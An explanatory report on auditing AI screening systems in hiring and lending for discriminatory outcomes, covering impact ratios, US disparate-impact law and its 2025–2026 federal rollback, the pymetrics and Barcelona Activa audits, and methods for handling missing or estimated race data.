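# Auditing AI Systems for Discriminatory Outcomes: Tests, Audit Trails, Explanations and Their Limits

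## What a discrimination audit looks for and who carries it out

A discrimination audit examines whether an AI system leads to worse outcomes for people of a particular race, sex, age or other legally protected group. Employers use software to sort job applications, lenders to approve or refuse credit, and public agencies to assess benefits and choose whom to investigate. An auditor compares outcomes across groups, looks for the cause of any gap, and weighs the organisation's reasons for it. Many of the legal ideas behind this work come from American employment law of the 1960s and 1970s. Since 2025, the US federal government has been abandoning one of the most important of these ideas.

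In a hypothetical example, a hospital hires clerks using software that scores each applicant's online form from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 70 or more get an interview, and no human reads the other forms. The company that built the software is the vendor. The hospital, which uses it to decide about people, is the deployer. In one year, 400 men and 300 women apply, and 200 of the men and 105 of the women score 70 or more.

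A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome. Here that outcome is an interview, and the rates are 50% for men and 35% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. The hospital would have had to interview 120 women, 15 more than it did, to reach 0.8. The rule is not conclusive by itself. A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, so auditors also run significance tests, and a plainly unlawful practice can still produce a ratio of 0.85.

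The impact ratio of 0.70 could have two quite different causes. The vendor might have built the software to take points off women's applications. That would be disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Or the software might not receive applicants' sex but award points for an unbroken employment record. Women take more career breaks to look after children, so fewer women reach 70. A rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group has a disparate impact, whatever its author intended. American hiring lawyers also call this adverse impact. The career break is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. An auditor who has only the pass rates can report the gap but cannot tell which cause produced it.

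### From Griggs to the 1991 statute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the prohibition also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power had required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the requirements were unlawful even without it. An employer could defend such a practice by showing that it was related to job performance.

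That finding about intent was open to doubt even then. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), cites historians of the case who point out that the company kept its jobs rigidly segregated by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. A legal dispute now centres on whether *Griggs* was about effects or about intent that nobody could prove.

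In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, based on the ruling. The Guidelines, which are the source of the four-fifths rule, treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it measures something relevant to the job. An employer can show that test scores correlate with good job performance, that the test's content resembles the work, or that the test measures a trait the work requires.

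*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made such claims harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed out that the cannery workforce was mostly nonwhite, while the staff in other jobs were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this disparity was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also required the workers to disprove the company's business justification, though the company had only to offer some evidence for it. Congress overrode that rule on the burden of proof in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

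The 1991 statute sets out three steps, which the hospital's rejected applicants would go through as follows.

1. *Disparity.* The applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. They would need the pass rates, and also evidence that the points for unbroken employment produced the gap.
2. *Business justification.* The hospital must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might show that clerks with unbroken records stay longer.
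3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* If the hospital succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt another practice that serves the purpose equally well with a smaller gap. Counting total years of experience, with or without breaks, might be one.

An impact ratio therefore covers only part of the first step. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", so much now depends on how strictly courts read them. The Supreme Court has also applied disparate impact outside Title VII, to age discrimination in employment in 2005 and to housing in 2015.

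The related European concept is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives extend the concept to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, though not in every area of life. The test resembles the American one in considering disadvantage first and justification second, but the directives contain no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

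### Who audits, and how much they can see

Each of the three steps calls for different evidence, and most auditors can get only some of it. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a survey of the field by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, distinguishes three types of audit by depth. The forum brings together the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. A governance audit reviews an organisation's policies and paperwork. An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. A technical audit examines the data, the code and the method. Which of these an auditor can carry out depends largely on who the auditor is.

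Internal auditors work for the vendor or the deployer and in principle have the best access to evidence. In practice, the two companies often hold different parts of it. The vendor has the code and the training data, which are the past examples the software used to derive its scoring. The deployer, here a hospital, has the records of who applied and who got the job. Internal auditors report to managers, who can act early on a bad result but can also keep it to themselves.

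An external audit is done by someone outside both the vendor and the deployer. If either company pays for it, it is a commissioned audit, and the auditor sees only what the contract allows. This is typically a file of past decisions and some documentation, and less often the model itself. The client usually sets the scope too. People consulted by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum complained that clients supplied inconsistent documentation and that anyone could enter the market without proving their competence. The regulators concluded that an auditor can give advice but not assurance where there is no agreed standard. New York City has since required annual audits of some hiring tools, which creates demand for commissioned audits, but the vendor or deployer still pays for them.

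Regulators can compel companies to give them access to their systems. The British competition authority can demand data and code and summon individuals to interviews, and the data protection regulator can run tests on a company's premises. Australia's competition regulator used this kind of access to examine the hotel site Trivago, and found that its ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions. That was a consumer case and did not involve race or sex, but such findings are hard to establish from outside. Regulators have the capacity to examine only a few systems this closely, and if they rely on private auditors to cover more, they give up some control over how the work is done.

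Academics, journalists and campaign groups also audit systems without being invited to. They usually have query access, meaning they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but cannot see its code, training data or past decisions. Some create accounts with chosen characteristics and record how a live service treats them. Others obtain past decisions by other means. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, compared the risk scores that a tool called COMPAS had given to people arrested in the United States with whether those people reoffended within two years. The main advantage of uninvited auditors is that they choose their own questions, but they risk legal action for collecting data from websites, and companies have little reason to cooperate with them.

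Applied to the hospital, the three kinds of access allow the following.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send in two applications that differ only in a career break, and compare the scores | How the real applicants fared, and why the scores differ |
| Past decisions | Calculate the pass rates of the men and women who applied | How the software would have scored the same person with a different history |
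| Code and training data | Find where the points for unbroken employment come from, and build alternatives | What recruiters did with the scores, unless past decisions come too |

Audit trails and explanations can fill some of these gaps. An audit trail is the stored record of what a system received, what it produced, which version was running, and what people then did. Auditors can use it to reconstruct decisions. An explanation describes which inputs drove a score, or what change to them would have altered the decision. It can direct an auditor to a feature such as the career break.

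Even with full access, a clean audit result is weak evidence about a model that the vendor has since retrained. Vendors retrain many models on new data, some of them weekly or daily, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warns that earlier measurements may no longer hold afterwards.

### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

An auditor can measure a disparity under any legal regime, but what the organisation must do about it depends on the law, and US federal policy on this has reversed in under two years. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement. The EEOC then dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank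 regulator, removed disparate impact from its examiners' manual, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked the office for its opinion.

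The office first argues that nearly every job requirement falls harder on one protected group or another. If a gap alone can expose an employer to liability, a cautious employer will watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust its practices until the gap closes, which is itself a decision based on race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office reasons that the government may not push private employers into doing so on its behalf. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city.

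On this view, disparate impact can be used only to detect hidden intent. The office found support in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office then reinterpreted each of the three steps. Under its reading, background checks, aptitude tests and school-leaving requirements count as job-related from the start, and an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. The person complaining must prove that the practice itself caused the gap and offer an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claim fails. The hospital would very probably win under these tests, since an employer can easily give a plausible reason for preferring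 unbroken employment.

The office also condemned the 1978 validation rules as too burdensome, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study. It accepted that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination, and it took no position on age discrimination.

The first reply is that the opinion has limited legal force. Epstein Becker Green stress that it binds only the EEOC, that it is neither a court ruling nor an act of Congress, and that no court had yet taken up its tests when they wrote. Ogletree Deakins (2026), another law firm that advises employers, add that an agency cannot remove the claim or the employer's defence, because both are in the statute. The text of the 1991 Act supports this point, although firms that sell compliance advice have some interest in keeping clients worried.

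The opinion's legal argument has weaknesses. *Griggs* imposed liability despite a finding of no intent, and the office can only answer that the risk of intent was serious. The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, which is hard to reconcile with presuming it. *Ricci* offers support to both sides. New Haven lost because it had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact suit, so the law already penalised employers who overreacted to a gap. The worry about pressure is still serious. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability without adequate safeguards could lead defendants to adopt racial quotas, but nobody can be confident how it would rule on Title VII.

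The sharpest disagreement for auditors is over what an employer may do with an audit's result. Suppose the hospital responds to its audit by dropping the points for unbroken employment for everybody. The same rule then applies to applicants of either sex, and under the traditional view, audits are meant to lead to such changes. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains, in the context of race, that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. If courts agreed, an employer could be sued for acting on a finding of racial disparity.

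Meanwhile, the EEOC voted on 8 October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Its published agenda scheduled the final rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027, though Ogletree Deakins cautions that such dates are aspirations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Employers may not gain much from the rescission, because they would lose the recognised method of proving that a procedure is job-related but could still face claims that require such proof. The federal government's personnel office, OPM (2026), has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

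In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The rule removes the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau adopted it as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Two lawsuits followed, the first from the National Fair Housing Alliance, as WRE News reported in *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing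 them.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted 2 to 0 in August 2026 to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still bring disparate-treatment claims over credit. The commission lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" in a footnote to its policy statement, and concedes in another footnote that the statement does not override state or local law. The Education Department had dropped disparate impact for schools two weeks earlier, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

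State law and private suits therefore matter more now. Employees can still bring disparate-impact claims in federal court without the EEOC. Epstein Becker Green report that New York and New Jersey expanded such liability in December 2025, that Illinois and Maryland passed bills to write it into statute, and that California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised it. A company that hires across the country has to meet the strictest of these laws wherever it applies, so it still has reason to calculate selection rates. For now, though, no federal agency has both the power to demand the data and the will to use that power to look for disparate impact.

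### The European timetable

The European Union has postponed duties that would make its law on indirect discrimination easier to enforce against software. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes most systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. Their vendors will have to examine training data for possible bias and build in automatic logging, both of which would help an auditor. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The extension is meant to give businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still in development. Until December 2027, a job applicant in the EU who suspects that a scoring system is unfair can rely on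 the law of indirect discrimination, but the AI Act will not require the vendor to have built in the logging that would help to prove the case.

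## Choosing what to measure: one job, one stage or the whole system

The hospital in the earlier example hired for one job, so its auditor had one pair of selection rates to compare. Most audits are more complicated, because an employer may fill dozens of jobs with the same software, a vendor may serve a hundred employers, and each application may go through several rounds of screening. An auditor must first choose which decisions to count together, and this choice can determine whether a system passes.

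Suppose that an employer is filling two jobs, and that 500 people from group X and 500 from group Y apply.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 for Y |
| Job B | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 0.74 for X |

In job A, group Y falls below the four-fifths threshold. In the pooled figures, group X falls below it instead, even though X applicants had at least as good a chance as Y applicants in each job. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most Y applicants applied for job A, where the employer takes nearly two in three, while most X applicants applied for job B, where it takes three in ten. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would miss the gap in job A and might start looking for discrimination against X.

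Pooling can also hide gaps when both groups apply for the same jobs in the same proportions. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a 2026 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out in the average, but a Black applicant who misses out on a finance job gains nothing from other people's warehouse recommendations.

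### The tests that pymetrics passed

Those researchers had been studying pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants with computer games. The games record how people play, including how much risk they take and how fast they process information. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the staff.

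Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race. Its policy is to release a model only if it passes the four-fifths rule for sex and for race in this group.

In 2020 pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to check whether its software carried out this policy. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit in detail. The auditors had unusually good access. They read the source code and internal manuals, and received the working files for seven models built for real clients. They concentrated on the only model for which they had the full data.

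The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They tried and failed to make the software approve a biased model by giving it manipulated data about a client's staff. Nothing in the software stopped a careless data scientist from releasing an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague. The amount of missing game data differed between racial groups, but the company's method of filling the gaps did not substantively change the test results.

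The audit team took several steps to protect its independence. Pymetrics paid the university before seeing the findings and did not know which tests the auditors would run. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it in public. The auditors kept the right to publish their results, good or bad, but not the company's code, data or manuals. They posted the contract and budget on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*, with a promise by the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, not to work for a competitor. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the auditors write that the company did not alter their methods or results.

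Pymetrics passed its audit, but the audit had important stated limitations. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of that rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also left out the company's yearly re-tests of models in use.

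Wilson and colleagues therefore examined a model before release, applied to a reference group. The people who apply for a particular job may play differently from that group, and a ratio of 0.85 in the reference group could be 0.70 among them. The researchers saw this risk and considered the yearly re-tests a reasonable way to catch it, but they did not check that the re-tests worked.

The vendor's own researchers later studied models that had screened about 400,000 real applicants for 26 employers. Across those models, the impact ratio for Black compared with white applicants averaged 0.93. The standard deviation was 0.10, so some models may well have fallen below 0.8, but the researchers published averages, overall and by type of job, rather than each model's ratio.

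### The same vendor, job by job

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records needed to break such averages down. Pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each record included the model's score and recommendation. A position drew about 2,400 applications on average, so the researchers assume that employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model had not recommended.

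The data agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no power to veto or edit the findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start to fix the problem and have its efforts described in the publication. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement ended, so nobody can repeat the analysis without the company's cooperation.

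Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Asian applicants (53.3%) and Hispanic applicants (56.8%) also cleared the threshold. Averaging the ratios from each position instead lowers the figure for Black applicants to 0.84, which still passes.

The researchers then counted a position as failing if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. For Black applicants, 82 of the 772 positions that the researchers could test failed, or 10.62%. These positions received 25.87% of applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied for at least one. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions failed, and these received 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 11,500 more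 applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have got through.

Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the failures. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, a narrow pass, although one in six of the positions failed. Architecture and engineering, which contained very few positions, was the only occupational group with an overall ratio below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

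The count of 82 is conservative. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some gaps by chance, and the count would have been 136 if the researchers had not corrected for this. They also excluded more than half of the positions, because they required at least 30 applicants for each position who had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they underestimated the problem. That is plausible for the number of failing positions, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who do not.

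These results show that the company's safeguards failed to prevent adverse impact in use. The 2021 auditors may still have been right about the code, since a model can pass when tested on a reference group and fail among actual applicants. The results do not show whether pymetrics later withdrew the failing models, as its policy required. They also do not establish unlawful discrimination, because the researchers had no evidence on how well the games predict job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

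There is a good legal argument for measuring each position separately. The Uniform Guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the test was designed to identify discrimination by a single employer. No applicant competes for 1,746 positions at once, so a vendor's total does not correspond to any decision an applicant faced. But New York City's guidance on its mandatory audits appears to let vendors merge data from many employers.

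### The same person across many employers

Even a job-by-job audit can miss a harm that builds up across employers. Pymetrics reuses each person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues therefore followed individual applicants from one position to the next. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied for ten.

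To judge whether this was more than expected, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. For example, if four positions each reject 40% of applicants independently, all four would reject about 2.6% of the people who apply for all of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The actual rate of total rejection was higher than the rate calculated this way at every number of applications. The figure for ten applications is shaky because only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them is about 20 people.

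The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. But real people don't apply for every job, so the researchers then limited the simulation to models that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually faced. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

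It is less clear that the pattern is unfair. Some people may suit fewer jobs than others, and even a good screening system would then reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, the rejections did look independent. But Kline and colleagues had deliberately made their applicants about equally appealing, so there were no consistently weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. Their evidence shows that one vendor's decisions about a person tend to go the same way, and a job-by-job audit would not detect this.

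### One stage or the whole process

A recommendation from pymetrics is only one step towards a job, and the researchers did not know whom the employers eventually hired. Gaps at successive stages can cancel out or accumulate. If software shortlists 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women at that stage is 0.75. If managers then hire 12 women and 12 men, the ratio over the whole process is 1.0. An auditor who compares only applicants with hires will find no gap, although some women lost their chance of an interview because of the software. Three stages with a ratio of 0.9 each would all pass, but their combined ratio would be 0.73.

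Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through a whole process of this kind. The author works for the auditing organisation Eticas and examined Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, which finds candidates for employers using a search platform called TalentClue. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. The process has seven stages:

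1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and makes the final choice.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference is not statistically significant and corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. At shortlisting, however, the results depended heavily on the kind of vacancy.

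| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in better-paid and full-time jobs. The gap was also wide among candidates aged 46 to 55, where the ratio was 0.77. In property and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

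Galdón-Clavell is only partly right to present the contrast as one between auditing a model and auditing a whole process. The comparison of registered with hired candidates already spanned the whole process, and it concealed the gaps because it pooled every vacancy and skipped the stages in between. Nobody could audit the model itself, because the vendor did not disclose how TalentClue matches and ranks people and the agency kept no record of the profiles that a search left out. Analysts could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. Galdón-Clavell therefore cannot separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates.

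The data have other weaknesses. The agency did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist, so the reassuring figure for hires may be incomplete. Sex is missing from 24% of the records, and the data include no information on skills or experience, which might explain part of the gaps. One candidate can also appear in many pairings, so significance tests that treat the pairings as independent tend to exaggerate how certain a result is.

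The period also matters, because an auditor who looked only at 2022 would have reached a much milder conclusion than one who looked at 2017. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell by half, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both men's and women's rates would have reduced the gap to roughly 3 points, so women's relative position probably improved too.

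The data may leave some people out. Adults aged 55 and over are 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, but the data contain practically none of them. They may not have registered, or someone may have dropped them while preparing the data. An auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for people who are absent. The auditor would notice the omission only by comparing the candidates with the local workforce, as Galdón-Clavell did.

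### Fixing the unit in advance

An auditor can sensibly start with one set of applicants who competed for the same job under the same rule in the same period. If an employer hires cashiers at ten branches with one model and one pass mark, the auditor can reasonably pool the branches to get a larger sample. Pooling is much harder to defend when the model, the pass mark or the work differs.

Within each job, the auditor should calculate a ratio for every stage at which people drop out, and another for the whole process. The stage ratios help identify the particular practice behind a disparity, as American law generally requires, and show whether the vendor or the deployer needs to act. The overall ratio reveals small gaps that add up across stages.

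Comparing people only within the same type of job also misses how they are sorted into jobs. In Barcelona, the vacancies matched with women offered an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. An auditor who compares women with men only within each salary band would miss this sorting. People who played the pymetrics games had chosen which jobs to apply for, so the position is a natural unit for that audit. When an agency or an algorithm matches people with jobs, the auditor has to measure the matching as well.

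An auditor who can choose among many defensible units can also keep dividing the data until one comparison fails. In 20 independent comparisons between groups with equal prospects, the chance of at least one gap that looks significant at the usual 5% level is 64%. Galdón-Clavell divides the candidates by sector, salary, hours, age, education and origin but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The gaps by salary and hours are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but an isolated result for one sector deserves less trust.

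Dividing people into smaller groups also lowers the impact ratio automatically. Each group is compared with the one selected at the highest rate, and when an auditor splits racial groups by sex, the highest rate among the smaller groups is at least as high as the highest among the larger ones. In the pymetrics data, the average ratio was 0.96 for white applicants, but 0.92 for white men and 0.91 for white women. Part of the drop from 0.84 for all Black applicants to 0.80 for Black women is therefore arithmetic. The split still revealed a serious problem, since 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that failed for them. The 2021 auditors had agreed not to examine this combination of race and sex, among others.

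A company can use the same technique to hide a problem, by splitting its applicants into units so small that no gap reaches statistical significance. To guard against both abuses, the auditor should define the unit in writing before seeing any outcomes: the jobs, stages, period and groups, the minimum numbers, and the reason for each choice. In a commissioned audit, the client should not choose the unit alone, since it could try several privately and publish the one that passes. The auditor should report the pooled and separate results together. A gap found outside the plan is still worth investigating, but the auditor should treat it as provisional until they have checked it on later applicants.

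## Finding out who belongs to which group

An audit plan names the groups to compare, but the auditor still has to find out which applicants belong to them. A hospital hiring clerks may have each applicant's sex on file but not their race. A US car lender generally may not ask about either. The auditor can ask people, look them up in another dataset, estimate their race from their names and addresses, or use labels that observers assigned. All of these methods produce errors, which can turn a failing impact ratio into a passing one, or the reverse.

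### Asking people

US federal guidelines prefer self-reported race, according to *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026). The main difficulty is that many people do not report it, including about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data. The paper also cites evidence that people who report their race differ economically from those who do not.

Such differences can hide a gap. In the hospital example, 200 of 400 men and 105 of 300 women got an interview, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose all the men state their sex, but 100 women leave the question blank, and 20 of those women got an interview. Among the women who answered, 85 of 200 got an interview, or 42.5%, so the measured ratio is 0.85 and the hospital passes.

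The auditor can calculate how wrong this figure might be. There are 100 blank forms, 20 of them successful. If men submitted the 20 successful forms and women the other 80, the ratio for women would be 0.58. If it were the other way round, women would have done better than men, and the ratio for men would be 0.87. Every result that fits the evidence lies between these two extremes, which are called bounds. Here the bounds are too wide for 0.85 to count as a secure pass.

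An audit report should state how many demographic labels are missing and give the outcomes of the people who lack them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes five cases from one benchmark in which a reported rate shrinks or reverses once the reader has the missing context.

### What US lenders may ask

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Not knowing an applicant's race makes it harder for a lender to act on it, but also harder to check for disparities. The FDIC, a bank regulator, lists exceptions for monitoring, requests from a court or enforcement agency, and special-purpose credit programmes. Mortgage lenders have to collect data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. The Federal Reserve's 2003 rule, *Equal Credit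 Opportunity*, added an exception for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance.

Small-business lenders must start collecting such data on 1 January 2028. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, the final rule leaves out detailed race and ethnicity categories. It also no longer automatically treats a low response rate as evidence that the lender discouraged applicants from answering, so the new data may have large gaps.

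### Linking to other records

An auditor can sometimes match applicants to a dataset in which the same people have stated their race. Researchers have linked bank accounts to voter files, since six southern US states ask voters for their race, and credit scores to mortgage records. But privacy law often prevents linking, and people missing from the second dataset drop out of the audit. People who never registered to vote, for instance, may well differ from those who did.

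When an auditor can't match individual records across datasets, they may still be able to combine summary tables. A lender might know approvals by postcode and income, while official statistics give race by postcode and income. Many combinations of race and approval would fit both tables, and the smallest and largest disparities among them set bounds on the actual disparity. In the tests in *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), such bounds always contained the true value, but the tests used few variables and only one measure of fairness.

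### Estimating race from a name and an address

The most widely used method of estimation in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial make-up of a surname with that of a neighbourhood. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) gives the formula:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

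In this example, a person named Smith lives in an invented neighbourhood of 1,000 adults, of whom 550 are Black, 300 white, 100 Hispanic and 50 Asian. The national figures below are the ones the CFPB used.

1. *Surname.* Look up the racial make-up of everyone called Smith. In the 2000 census, 22.22% were Black and 73.35% white.
2. *Area.* For each group, find the share of its adults nationwide who live in this neighbourhood. The 550 Black residents are 20.03 of every million Black adults in the country, and the 300 white residents are 1.91 of every million white adults.
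3. *Product.* Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. *Scaling.* Divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 100%.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Residents per million of the group | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22.22% | 20.03 | 4.45 | 75.3% |
| White | 73.35% | 1.91 | 1.40 | 23.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 4.20 | 0.02 | 0.3% |

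The estimate of 75% is higher than the Black share of both the neighbourhood (55%) and people named Smith (22%). Black people make up about 12% of American adults, so being named Smith makes a person more likely to be Black and raises the estimate based on the address.

The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives with the same name live near one another. The method also needs the person's surname to be on the census list, and the 2000 list covered only about 90% of the population. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the census often undercounts minorities and that its list omits many of their rarer surnames.

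The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had stated their race. In 95% of random pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black. But an auditor who turns these probabilities into yes-or-no labels misses many people. With a threshold of 80%, the auditor would count 8,314 Hispanic applicants instead of the actual 11,073. The result is worse for Black applicants. Smith, at 75%, would not be counted as Black, and in the CFPB's tables only 4,630 of 11,871 Black applicants, or 39%, reach the threshold.

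The CFPB therefore used the probabilities directly, so that Smith would count as roughly three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one. This avoids the undercount, but the probabilities added up to 14,262 Black applicants, 20% too many, probably because mortgage applicants are more often white than the population as a whole.

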